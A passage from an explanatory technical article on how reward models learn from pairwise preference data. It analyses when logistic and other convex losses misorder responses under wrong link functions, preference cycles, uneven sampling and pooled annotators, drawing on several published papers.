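The order reverses because log-odds grow more than proportionally with the gap under a probit link. A's lead over D consists of two short steps and B's is one long step, so the logistic scores understate A's lead relative to B's. In this chain, B ranks above A whenever it is worse than A by less than 0.18. Longer chains widen this range. If A's lead over D consisted of three steps of 1, B could be up to 0.52 worse than A and still rank above it, even though A would win almost 70% of direct comparisons at that gap.

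No other algorithm could determine whether A or B is better from these three pairs, even with unlimited data, without knowing something about the link. If the annotators followed a logistic link instead, with true gaps of 1.668, 1.668 and 3.521, they would produce exactly the same frequencies, but B would be better than A. Since A is better in the probit case, an algorithm that ranks either response first is wrong under one of the two links. The order is not identifiable from these comparisons, so the problem is the choice of pairs, not the loss.

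One shared opponent would be enough to identify the order. If annotators compare both A and B with C, then A is better exactly when η(A, C) > η(B, C), because the link is increasing. If these were the only two comparisons, the logistic loss would also get the order right under any common link.

Direct comparisons of A with B, however rare, also identify the order, because with unlimited data they show that A wins 54% of the time. But the logistic minimizer can still get the order wrong. The four pairs now form a loop, so no scores fit all of them, and the minimizer spreads the misfit around the loop, with the least on the most frequent pairs. If A–B makes up 1% of comparisons and the other three pairs share the rest equally, B's score is still 0.09 higher than A's. The order is right only when A–B makes up more than about 3.1%.

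Here the loss itself causes the error. The true qualities give the right sign on all four pairs, but they have a higher logistic loss than scores that reverse A and B. A loss whose implied link is the probit would recover the true qualities at any weight. The excess misranking risk barely reflects the mistake, since at a weight of 1% the wrong sign adds only 0.08 percentage points to the error rate. But a developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score would keep B.

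### Other links and other losses

The same construction makes any fixed loss of this kind fail when its implied link differs from the true link by more than a change of units. Let the loss have a continuous, invertible implied link G, and suppose annotators follow F. On a chain, as on a single pair, a true gap t becomes the score difference g(t) = G⁻¹(F(t)). If G and F differ by more than a change of units, g(t) is not proportional to t, so g(a) + g(b) differs from g(a + b) for some positive gaps a and b.

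If g(a) + g(b) is smaller, the order can be reversed when A is above C by a, C is above D by b, and B is above D by slightly less than a + b. A is then the better response, but B gets the higher score. If g(a) + g(b) is larger and B is instead above D by slightly more than a + b, A wrongly gets the higher score. In both cases, adding the pair A–B with a small enough weight makes the order identifiable while barely changing the scores. So for every fixed loss there are a link, a set of qualities and a comparison distribution for which the minimizer has the wrong order, even though the data determine the right one. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* finds serious theoretical obstacles for surrogate losses in the more general setting of partial preference data.

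The squared loss can cause a large reversal. It orders A and B correctly in the table, but only because it errs in the opposite direction. Its score difference for a single pair can't exceed 1, while the two steps from D up to A add up to 1.365, so it would rank A above B however good B was. If B's true quality were 1, B would win 82% of direct comparisons with A and still get the lower score. The exponential loss has the same implied link as the logistic loss apart from units, so the two always give the same order on a chain.

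Logistic training has the same problem if annotators sometimes answer carelessly. If they choose at random in 10% of comparisons and otherwise follow Bradley–Terry, then F(t) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(t). No response wins more than 95% of the time, so the score difference on a single pair can't exceed 2.94. Suppose A is 2 above C, C is 2 above D, and B is 6 above D. The log-odds for A over C and C over D add up to 3.36, while the log-odds for B over D are 2.90. A therefore gets the higher score, even though B is better by 2 and would win 84% of direct comparisons with A. Probit and logistic curves are so similar that reversals between them mostly affect close pairs. Random answers change the shape of the link much more at large gaps, and they seem a more likely problem in real annotation.

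If the developer drew both responses independently from one distribution, the logistic loss would give the right order in all of these examples. In the original probit example, with all six pairs equally common, A wins 78.6% of its comparisons and B wins 74.9%.

### Order consistency and classifiers for single responses

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs order consistency, and they question whether it needs the Bradley–Terry form. Their theorem assumes that the model agrees with annotators on at least a fraction 1 − δε of comparisons, where ε is below 0.15. If annotators are also accurate enough on all but a fraction κ of pairs, the model agrees with the true order on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of them. For ε = δ = 0.05, annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time and the model must agree with them on 99.75% of comparisons, yet the theorem guarantees only 75% −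 κ. Adding the annotators' error rate to the model's rate of disagreement with them gives a better bound, about 97% − κ. Neither bound applies to noisy data, because no model can agree with annotators that often. The excess misranking risk is more informative there.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative to pairwise training. They split each comparison into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response, and use its log-odds as the score. This doesn't require a network that subtracts two scores, so developers can use standard tools such as decision trees. Sun and colleagues show that if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of winning are at least the true quality minus a constant, but this bound alone does not guarantee that the scores put responses in the right order.

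The earlier result on win rates applies here. An unrestricted classifier trained with the logistic loss predicts the share of comparisons that a response wins, so its score is the log-odds of the average win rate. With independent sampling, this score gives the same Borda order as pairwise logistic training, and only the gaps between scores differ. For the three responses with qualities 0, 1 and 2 and a probit link, neighbouring scores are 1.22 apart with the classifier and 1.73 apart with pairwise training.

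Without independent sampling, the classifier fails more easily than pairwise training. It ignores the quality of each response's opponents, so a response that meets only weak ones scores too high. In the four-response chain, it puts B above A by 1.85, ten times the error of pairwise training. It can fail even when the link is logistic. A response of quality 2 that meets only its equals wins 50% of comparisons, while one of quality 1 that meets only responses of quality 0 wins 73% and gets the higher score. Pairwise logistic training would order these two responses correctly if some chain of comparisons connected them.

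Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models' responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They simulated annotators with existing reward models, setting the preference probability to σ(βΔ) for a quality gap Δ. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed text embeddings as input. To test them, the researchers generated 500 responses to each test prompt, kept the one with the highest learned score, and measured how much the annotating model's score improved.

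The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry networks, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier. They also did better at every training-set size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry networks were ahead only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. These results are useful for choosing a method with limited data, but they don't show what happens under a wrong link, because the simulated annotators followed a logistic link in every run. Both methods give the same order in the limit under random sampling, so the differences must come from finite data, the limits of the networks or the training procedure.

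The same experiments included comparisons between responses to different prompts. Responses to one prompt are often close in quality, which makes labels less accurate. If qualities are normally distributed with variance 1 and β = 1, annotators label only 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly; if the standard deviation doubles, they label 77.8% correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the shape of the quality distribution, random pairs across prompts have larger quality gaps on average and more accurate labels. In their experiments, cross-prompt comparisons gave better reward models than same-prompt ones. The gain was largest when they built each same-prompt pair from the two middle-ranked of ten responses, and it mostly disappeared when they used the best and the worst.

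Random cross-prompt pairs also extend the independent-sampling result. If each item is a prompt and a response, and both items in a pair come from one pool, the same argument shows that the loss recovers the right order over the whole pool. Same-prompt pairs don't determine how scores for different prompts compare. The benefit depends on annotators using the same link when they compare answers to different prompts as when they compare answers to the same prompt. The simulated annotators did so because one reward model scored everything, but people may find such comparisons much harder.

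### Collecting pairs in practice

Independent sampling works because A and B meet the same opponents in the same proportions. Several common ways of collecting data break this condition.

Developers often pool comparisons from successive versions of a model. Even if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same version, they are not independent in the pooled data, because responses from an early version are mostly compared with other early responses. The four-response chain can arise this way if one version produces only A and C, the next only C and D, and the last only D and B.

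Another common design takes one response from each of two sources, such as a new model and an old one. Suppose the first source produces A 5% of the time and D otherwise, while the second produces B 5% of the time and C otherwise. A is usually compared with C, and B with the weaker D. Under the probit link, the logistic loss wrongly scores B 0.06 above A, even though annotators sometimes compare the two directly. If the developer instead chose the source of each response by a separate coin toss, both responses would come from the same mixture and the order would be right.

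Selection after sampling has a similar effect. A developer may use an existing reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, pair responses of similar estimated quality, or drop pairs on which annotators disagree. In each case, whether a pair enters the data depends on the two responses jointly. Ranking several independent samples and using every pair is harmless, because each pair still consists of two independent draws.

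Edited responses are a more extreme case. If an annotator improves a response and the data record the edited version as the winner, each version may be compared only with the other. Pukdee and colleagues treat such data as a warning sign, though for a different reason. They prove that if the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. Editing strongly violates this independence because the winner resembles the loser.

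The winner and loser are independent if a developer generates winners with a good model and, separately, losers with a bad one. This differs from drawing both responses from one distribution and then judging them. With two separate models, the link is logistic by construction, and the logistic loss recovers the scores whatever the models are. But those scores describe the difference between the two models, and they match the annotators' order only if the good model consistently favours better responses.

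Pukdee and colleagues also measure how well a set of comparisons ties scores together. For each pair of scoring functions in the model class, they divide how much the two functions differ on the compared pairs by how much they differ on the responses of interest. The smallest such ratio is the connectivity degree. If it is low, two functions can nearly agree on the data and still order other responses differently. When each of four responses has its own score, comparing all six pairs equally often gives a connectivity degree 3.4 times that of comparing only the three pairs in a chain equally often.

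In an experiment on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, using test labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average learned score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
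| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the least accurate models. They also concentrate on safety, so a mismatch of subject could explain much of the difference, and four datasets are too few to separate the two causes. Connectivity controls how errors from limited data spread when the link is right. A wrong link can still reverse the order when connectivity is high. For example, adding 1% of A–B comparisons to the chain closes the loop but leaves A and B in the wrong order.

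## Preferences that no difference of scores can fit

Closing the loop in the four-response chain left preferences that no set of scores could match. The reason is arithmetic. For any three responses to a prompt, score differences cancel:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₁) = 0.

Preferences don't have to satisfy this constraint, and using a larger network doesn't remove it. Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences violate it and bound the resulting loss for DPO.

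### Curl and triangle-curl

Write f*(y, y') = log(η/(1 − η)) for the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y', which is the best unrestricted prediction under the logistic loss. The curl of three responses is the sum of the log-odds around them:

curl(y₁, y₂, y₃) = f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁).

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. Each majority has log-odds of 0.847, so under Bradley–Terry the log-odds for A over C must be 1.695, or a majority of 84.5%. If A beats C in 75% of comparisons, the log-odds are 1.099 and the curl is 0.596. These preferences are strongly transitive, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit them exactly.

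If scores do fit, every curl is zero. To prove the converse, choose any response y₀ and give each response y the score s(y) = f*(y, y₀). Since swapping two responses changes the sign of f*, zero curl around y, y' and y₀ means that

f*(y, y') = f*(y, y₀) − f*(y', y₀) = s(y) − s(y').

Triangle-curl, written I, is the average squared curl over prompts and three responses drawn independently from the response distribution. Squaring stops positive and negative curls from cancelling. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds for almost every pair.

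### The closest score differences

When curl isn't zero, Wills and colleagues split the log-odds into a part that scores can fit and a remainder. They give each response the score

s*(y) = average of f*(y, U) over a random response U.

The remainder, f*(y, y') − (s*(y) − s*(y')), averages to zero over the opponents of any fixed response. It is therefore uncorrelated with every score difference, which makes s* the best fit to the log-odds in mean squared error. The score differences cancel around a triangle, so the curl equals the sum of three remainders. The remainders on different sides are also uncorrelated, so the mean squared remainder is exactly I/3.

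The earlier example has three equally likely responses with qualities 2, 1 and 0 and a probit link. The log-odds are 1.668 for each pair of neighbours and 3.760 for the outer pair, so the curl has size 0.424. The scores s* put neighbours 1.810 apart and the outer responses 3.619 apart, which leaves a remainder of size 0.141 on every pair.

Training with the logistic loss gives different scores, with neighbours 1.728 apart, because that loss penalises errors in log-odds less when a majority is very large. The two sets of scores can also rank the responses differently. Suppose A beats C in 99.9% of comparisons, B beats C in 90%, and B beats A in 60%. If all three pairs are equally common, s* ranks A first because of its huge log-odds against C, while the logistic loss ranks B first because B has the higher average win rate. So s* is useful for bounding the loss but doesn't describe the scores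 that training produces.

### Bounds on the loss

For any class S of scoring functions, Wills and colleagues prove that

lowest excess logistic risk in S ≤ (1/8) · D(S) + (1/24) · I,

where D(S) is the smallest mean squared difference between the score differences of a function in S and those of s*. The constants come from the shape of the loss. Its second derivative is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which never exceeds 1/4, so a prediction that misses the log-odds by e costs at most e²/8. Applying this to the mean squared remainder, I/3, gives I/24.

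A lower bound needs the loss to be curved enough everywhere. If all true preference probabilities and all probabilities that functions in S predict lie between δ and 1 − δ, for some δ below 1/2, then

(δ²/6) · I ≤ lowest excess logistic risk in S.

Under these conditions, any violation of Bradley–Terry leaves an excess risk that no function in the class can remove. The bounds on it can be far apart. In the probit example, the lowest excess risk is about 0.00036, while the lower bound is at most 0.0000034 and the upper bound, for unrestricted scores, is 0.0017.

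Wills and colleagues then specialize the result to ReLU networks, an ordinary type of neural network, with scores clipped to lie between −B and B. They assume that s* is also bounded by B and varies smoothly with the network's d inputs, with a smoothness exponent γ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − α, a network that minimizes the average loss on n comparisons has an excess logistic risk of at most the sum of four terms:

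- network approximation: C · (1/(L²N²))^(2γ/d), where L and N set the depth and width and C is a constant;
- structure: I/24;
- estimation, from the flexibility of the class: 8 times its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs;
- estimation, from chance in the sample: 2M · √(log(2/α)/(2n)), where M = log(1 + e^(2B)).

A larger network reduces the approximation term but can raise the complexity term, and neither more data nor more capacity changes the structural term. This is why a bigger model may stop improving, but the bounds are too loose to predict when. Halving the approximation term requires multiplying L·N by 2^(d/(4γ)), which is 2^1024 for γ = 1 and d = 4,096 inputs, a typical size for a language model's internal representation. With B = 2, α = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the sampling term is 0.109, so the square-root bound on misranking would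 allow an excess of 47 percentage points even if every other term were zero.

Wills and colleagues report no experiments and leave the estimation of triangle-curl from data to future work. They also exclude deterministic preferences, because a unanimous pair has infinite log-odds. Nearly unanimous preferences can also make the bound on excess misranking uninformative. With qualities 6, 3 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the probit preferences have a triangle-curl of about 12.6, which gives a bound above 1 even though the lowest excess logistic risk is below one in a million.

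### Curl and the order of responses

Curl measures how badly scores fit the log-odds, and scores that fit badly can still put responses in the right order. In the original probit example, the logistic minimizer orders the three responses perfectly even though the curl is not zero. Three random draws are all different with probability 2/9, and triples with a repeated response have no curl, so triangle-curl is 0.424² · 2/9 ≈ 0.040. The resulting bounds are looser than the perfect ordering requires, with excess logistic risk at most 0.0017 and excess misranking risk at most 0.058.

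A cycle can have the same triangle-curl. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 53.5% of comparisons, the three log-odds of 0.141 also add up to 0.424. The table compares these two cases with an example from the previous section, in which A beats both B and C in 55% of comparisons and B beats C in 95%. All scores are unrestricted, and the responses are equally likely.

| Preferences | Triangle-curl | Lowest excess logistic risk | Excess misranking the bound allows | Excess misranking at the logistic minimum |
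|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, qualities 2, 1, 0 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Cycle of 53.5% majorities | 0.040 | 0.0017 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| Majorities of 55%, 55%, 95% | 1.93 | 0.047 | 0.40 | 0.022 |

For the cycle, the logistic loss gives all three responses the same score. Any strict ranking would get two of the three pairs right and reduce the excess misranking to 0.016, but no ranking could reduce it to zero. In the last row, a correct ranking exists, but the logistic loss still places B above A. That row's triangle-curl is 48 times the cycle's, although its misranking is slightly lower.

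Triangle-curl therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless wrong link from real conflicts between preferences, partly because it uses log-odds, which tie it to the logistic link. If the developer had used a loss whose implied link is the probit, the best unrestricted predictions in the first row would be 1, 1 and 2, and their curl would be zero. Wills and colleagues note that their test for an exact fit also applies to the best predictions under other losses. No choice of link removes the curl in the other two rows. In a cycle, all three terms have the same sign under any link. In the last row, the two 55% majorities cancel and the 95% majority remains.

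Strong stochastic transitivity separates the cases better. It ensures the right order under independent sampling, however large the curl, and of the three cases only the probit preferences satisfy it.

### Pooled annotators and limited features

Curl can arise even when every annotator follows Bradley–Terry. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) models each annotator with separate utilities and a logistic link, then averages their choice probabilities. Suppose three equal groups give A, B and C the utilities (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). On each pair, two groups prefer one response by 1 and the third prefers the other by 2. The pooled result is a Condorcet cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 52.7% of comparisons.

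Their analysis also includes the features through which a reward model reads a response. The model first turns a response into an embedding, a list of numbers, and then computes a score from it. If two responses have the same embedding, they must get the same score. Let p be the pooled preference probability for a pair, and let p̃ be its average over all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart. For independently drawn responses, Dong and colleagues prove that the excess logistic risk of any reward r on that embedding is exactly

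average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, σ(r(y) − r(y'))).

They call the first average the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. The sum is exact because p̃ and the prediction are both constant within each group of indistinguishable pairs, so the log-ratio between them depends on p only through its average.

In the paper's example of this split, three equally likely responses have the binary features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two-thirds of comparisons. An embedding with only the first feature merges the first and third responses. Averaging then turns every probability into 1/2, which hides the cycle. The embedding loss is 0.038, and the agreement cost can be zero. Adding the second feature lowers the embedding loss to zero but raises the lowest possible agreement cost to 0.038, so the lowest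 total stays the same.

Dong and colleagues argue that this trade-off can make an embedding of intermediate size best. They tested this on synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement loss rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. But if each embedding contains all the information in the smaller ones, the lowest attainable total can't rise as dimensions are added, because a model can ignore the extra features. An intermediate minimum must therefore come from how they fitted or restricted the rewards. In the DPO version of the experiment, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, so they did not minimize the total at each dimension. The exact split of the total into two losses is more useful for separating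 sources of error than the claim about intermediate embeddings.

Like triangle-curl, the agreement cost is ambiguous, because it can be positive even when nobody disagrees about the order. Suppose all annotators agree that three responses have qualities 2, 1 and 0, but half choose y over y' with probability σ(0.5t) and half with probability σ(4t), where t is the quality of y minus that of y'. In the pooled data, the better response wins 80.2% of comparisons between neighbours and 86.5% between the outer pair. The curl has size 0.940, more than twice that of the probit example, so the agreement cost is positive.

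Dong and colleagues do separate the two effects in their lower bounds. One bound uses squared curl, as Wills and colleagues do, but weights each triple by the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its pairs and divides the average by 18. A weaker bound counts only triples that form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by a chosen margin. That count is zero for both the probit example and the annotators who differ only in consistency. For the cycle of two-thirds majorities, both bounds give 0.012, about a third of the true value.

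The bounds apply only to rewards that never predict a larger majority on a pair than p̃ gives. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the logistic minimizer in the probit example violates it because it predicts an 84.9% majority for neighbouring pairs whose true majority is 84.1%.

Structural error also changes as the policy changes. Dong and colleagues model repeated training by fitting a reward, shifting probability towards high-reward responses, and fitting again. The share of triples that form a cycle rises if high-reward responses appear in cycles more often than other responses, and falls if they appear less often. Total excess risk increased over ten rounds on synthetic data. Curl measured on the original model's responses may therefore be out of date after training.

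### What counts as misspecification

Pukdee and colleagues apply a narrower test than either of these analyses. They ask whether Bradley–Terry fits the pairs that annotators actually compare, and ignore all others. Their condition is that there is a positive number h(y) for each response such that, on every compared pair,

frequency of y beating y' / frequency of y' beating y = h(y)/h(y').

Multiplying these ratios around any loop of compared pairs gives 1, so the log-odds around the loop add up to zero. If annotators compare every pair, checking triangles is enough, because any longer loop breaks into triangles. With sparse data, checking triangles can miss a loop that doesn't add up to zero. For example, when comparisons of A and B close the four-response chain, the only loop has four pairs, so there is no triangle to check. The log-odds around that loop add up to −0.344.

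| Preferences and compared pairs | Bradley–Terry fits compared pairs | Cycle of majorities | Order under the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, qualities 2, 1, 0, all pairs equally often | No | No | Right |
| Probit chain of four responses | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Same chain, with A–B as 10% of comparisons | No | No | Right |
| Majorities of 55%, 55%, 95%, all pairs equally often | No | No | Wrong |
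| Cycle of 53.5% majorities, all pairs equally often | No | Yes | No right order exists |

We therefore can't judge from how well the model fits whether it orders the responses correctly. In the chain, adding direct comparisons of A and B makes the model misspecified but corrects the order.

Bradley–Terry holds if winners and losers are independent, but the converse is only partly true. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if Bradley–Terry fits, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. The actual data need not have that independence, so dependence is a reason to check the fit but doesn't prove that Bradley–Terry fails. For example, when annotators compare each edited response only with its original, the comparisons form no loops, so the preferences can't contradict one another. Bradley–Terry still can't fit them exactly, because the edited version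 always wins and finite scores can only approach a probability of 1.

The synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues also doesn't settle whether the loss recovers the right order of responses, because they altered the preferences in a way that left the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged. A wrong link function or a cycle in the preferences generally changes that model.

Pukdee and colleagues use "misspecification" differently in their bounds for finite data, to mean that Bradley–Terry holds but the true score lies outside the model class. Wills and colleagues put that error in the approximation term, separate from triangle-curl. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, features that merge different responses add to the embedding loss, while a score function too simple for its features adds to the agreement cost.

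These quantities are all hard to measure on ordinary preference data. Computing curl requires the log-odds of three connected pairs, which sparse comparisons rarely provide. Pukdee and colleagues suggest standard tests of conditional independence between winners and losers, but expect them to be difficult for high-dimensional data such as text. For each of many prompts, a developer could instead collect repeated judgments on every pair among a few responses. Such data would reveal large curls and clear cycles, and show whether strong transitivity holds.

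## When no convex surrogate can succeed

When strong transitivity fails, convex losses can get the order wrong even if the preferences contain no cycle and annotators compare every pair equally often. Suppose response 1 beats each of responses 2 and 3 in 51% of comparisons, and 2 beats 3 in 99%. This could happen if 2 and 3 are nearly the same, except that 3 contains an obvious mistake, and 1 has a different style that about half of annotators prefer. The order 1, 2, 3 matches the majority preference for every pair, but neither the logistic nor the squared loss recovers it.

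| Pair | Preference probability | Best logistic prediction for the pair alone | Logistic score difference | Squared-loss score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.51 | 0.040 | −0.691 | −0.307 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.51 | 0.040 | 0.783 | 0.347 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.99 | 4.595 | 1.474 | 0.653 |

Both losses rank response 2 first because they follow average win rates, and response 2 wins 74% of its comparisons while response 1 wins 51%. To rank first, response 1 would have to beat both other responses more than 66.3% of the time. The average logistic loss is 0.580 at its minimum and at least 0.606 for any scores that put response 1 level with or above response 2, so the ranking isn't due to a failure of optimization.

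A common link can't produce these preferences because they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Response 1 is better than response 2, so it should beat response 3 at least as often as response 2 does, but response 1 beats response 3 in only 51% of comparisons and response 2 beats it in 99%. The preferences are only weakly transitive, like those in the earlier example with majorities of 55%, 55% and 95%.

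Every strictly convex, differentiable loss with a negative slope at zero fails on some example of this kind. Suppose 1 wins exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others. A lead for 1 then adds as much loss as an equal deficit, and larger gaps add more, so the loss is smallest when 1's score is halfway between the other two. The 99% majority keeps 2 above 3, so 1 scores strictly below 2. Raising 1's win rates slightly above one half moves its score only slightly, so 2 still scores highest even though 1 now beats both others. The hinge loss isn't strictly convex, and in the 51/51/99 case it gives 1 and 2 the same score.

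The error adds only 0.67 percentage points to the misranking risk, because annotators barely prefer 1 to 2.

### Minimizing misranking is NP-hard

An ideal loss would be easy to minimize and would always lead to the scores with the lowest misranking risk. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) gave a reason to doubt that any such loss exists. The paper studies search engines, which order results for each query, but its setting also fits responses to a prompt. Each judgment is a set of arrows between items, possibly with weights, and the target loss adds up the weights of the arrows that the scores reverse. If each judgment is one comparison with a weight of 1, the expected target loss is the misranking risk.

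Their argument uses the minimum feedback arc set problem. Given points joined by arrows, the task is to delete as few arrows as possible so that no cycle remains. This is the same as ordering the points so that as few arrows as possible point backwards, because deleting the backward arrows removes every cycle.

We can turn any such diagram into preference data. Each point becomes a response, and each arrow becomes a pair that annotators compare. All pairs are equally common, and every annotator chooses the response at the arrow's tail. The misranking risk of a set of scores is the share of arrows that point backwards, so scores that minimize the risk also solve the feedback arc set problem. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the decision version of this problem is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a power of the number of responses) would imply that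 P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

Algorithms can minimize most convex functions to high accuracy in polynomial time. If minimizing a convex surrogate of this kind always led to the lowest misranking risk, these algorithms would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, no such surrogate can work for all preferences.

The argument is about what happens as the number of responses grows. A computer can try all 120 orders of five responses, but 20 responses have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The hard cases also require cycles among the majorities. Without a cycle, a sorting procedure can find, in polynomial time, an order that agrees with every majority. The hardness result therefore doesn't explain the 51/51/99 example, where the right order is obvious from the majorities but the loss still doesn't recover it.

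### One set of preferences that defeats every convex pairwise loss

Duchi and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on P ≠ NP and applies when the majorities have no cycle. It covers losses of the form

Σ w_ij φ(s_i − s_j),

where w_ij is the weight of judgments that i beats j and φ is convex with φ'(0) < 0. This includes the losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC when each response can have any score.

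Their lemma concerns three responses. Annotators always prefer 1 to 2 and always prefer 2 to 3, but they disagree about 1 and 3, with most of the weight on 1. The right order is 1, 2, 3. The lemma shows that no minimizer has this order if

w₂₃ < w₃₁w₁₂ / (w₁₃ + w₁₂).

In words, the loss fails when comparisons between 2 and 3 carry too little weight. The proof works with the slopes of φ. Write d₁₂ for s₁ − s₂, and similarly for the other pairs. At a minimum, the derivatives with respect to s₂ and s₁ are zero, which gives

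w₁₂φ'(d₁₂) = w₂₃φ'(d₂₃),
w₁₂φ'(d₁₂) + w₁₃φ'(d₁₃) = w₃₁φ'(−d₁₃).

Now suppose the order is right, so that d₁₂ and d₂₃ are positive and d₁₃ is larger than either.

- The slope of a convex function never falls as its argument rises, so φ'(−d₁₃) is at most φ'(0) and therefore negative. It is also at most φ'(d₂₃).
- The slope φ'(d₁₂) must be negative too. Otherwise φ'(d₁₃) would also be zero or positive, and the left side of the second equation couldn't equal the negative right side.
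- Replacing φ'(−d₁₃) by φ'(d₂₃) in the second equation, and then using the first to eliminate φ'(d₂₃), gives w₁₃φ'(d₁₃) ≤ (w₃₁w₁₂/w₂₃ − w₁₂)φ'(d₁₂).
- Under the lemma's condition, the bracket is larger than w₁₃. Since φ'(d₁₂) is negative, φ'(d₁₃) must be smaller than φ'(d₁₂). But d₁₃ is larger than d₁₂, so convexity rules this out.

The condition doesn't depend on φ, so a single set of preferences can make all of these losses fail. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, a 2013 extension of this work by the same researchers, uses weights that show how severe the failure can be. The last column below gives the scores that the logistic loss would produce for these weights.

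| Pair | Share of comparisons | Preference probability | Logistic score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 25% | 1 | 3.26 |
| 1 over 3 | 74% | 0.676 | 0.79 |
| 2 over 3 | 1% | 1 | −2.47 |

Response 2 wins every comparison with response 3, yet its score ends up 2.47 lower. Annotators mostly compare response 2 with the best response and always prefer the best response, while response 3 wins almost a third of its comparisons with the best response.

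The 2010 and 2013 papers call such cases low-noise because the preferences reinforce each other. If 1 leads 2 and 2 leads 3, the net weight favouring 1 over 3 must be at least the sum of the other two net weights. In the table, the neighbouring pairs have net weights of 0.25 and 0.01, and the outer pair has a net weight of 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26, so the condition holds with equality.

But a pair's net weight depends on both the size of its majority and how often annotators see it. The outer pair has the smallest majority of the three, and its net weight is the largest only because it makes up 74% of comparisons. Strong transitivity depends only on the majorities. It fails here because it requires 1 to beat 3 by at least as large a majority as 2 does. If all pairs were equally common and none were tied, the low-noise condition would imply strong transitivity, and smooth, strictly convex losses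 would then recover the order. The low-noise counterexamples therefore need uneven sampling or uneven weights.

Letting annotators grade the strength of their preferences doesn't solve the problem. The theorems cover losses that weight a judgment of strength Y by h(Y), for any continuous increasing h with h(0) = 0, and losses that require a larger score gap for a stronger preference, φ(s_i − s_j − h(Y)). In both cases, every convex φ of this kind gives the wrong order for some low-noise preferences.

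### Combining judgments before fitting scores

The remedy in *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* is to combine many judgments before applying the loss. Let w̄_ij be the average weight in favour of i over j for one prompt. The new loss keeps only the net preference on each pair:

Σ max(w̄_ij − w̄_ji, 0) φ(s_i − s_j).

If φ is convex and never increases, with φ'(0) < 0, this loss recovers the right order whenever the majority preferences have no cycle. Each pair now contributes a single term, which favours the majority's choice. Scaling up scores that are in the right order brings every term as close as we like to its lowest value. Scores that reverse a pair keep that pair's term at φ(0) or more, so the loss can't approach its minimum.

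In the 51/51/99 example, subtracting opposing votes leaves net preferences of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98, all in favour of the order 1, 2, 3. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give a hinge loss of zero. The ordinary loss does not subtract opposing votes, so the 49% of annotators who prefer response 2 to response 1 add a term that grows as response 1's score rises further above response 2's.

This requires enough judgments to identify each majority. With one judgment per pair, there is nothing to subtract, so the new loss is identical to the old one. On a pair with a 51% majority, a developer would need about 6,800 judgments for the sample majority to be right 95% of the time. Most preference datasets have far fewer judgments per pair. A developer could instead train a model to predict η from both responses and use its predictions as the averages, but the order would then depend on how well that model generalizes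 to pairs with few judgments.

The 2013 paper makes the approach practical by averaging the loss over all groups of k judgments for the same query, with k growing more slowly than the amount of data. The researchers tested a version of this on 10,000 web searches with about 100 results each. They simulated comparisons from known relevance scores, combined them into average log-odds, and fitted a linear scoring function to those averages. The pairwise logistic loss gave better rankings when k was small, but the combined judgments did better when k was larger, and their advantage became clearer as the number of comparisons rose from 200,000 to 1.6 million.

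The simulated judgments followed Bradley–Terry, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the link is wrong. With unrestricted scores and enough data, the pairwise logistic loss would have recovered the relevance scores exactly. Its disadvantage must come from the linear scoring function, the limited data or the measure of success. That measure gave more weight to the top of the list, and the competing loss was designed to match it.

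The 2010 paper has a simpler alternative, a linear loss with a penalty on large scores:

Σ w_ij (s_j − s_i) + ν Σ r(s_i),

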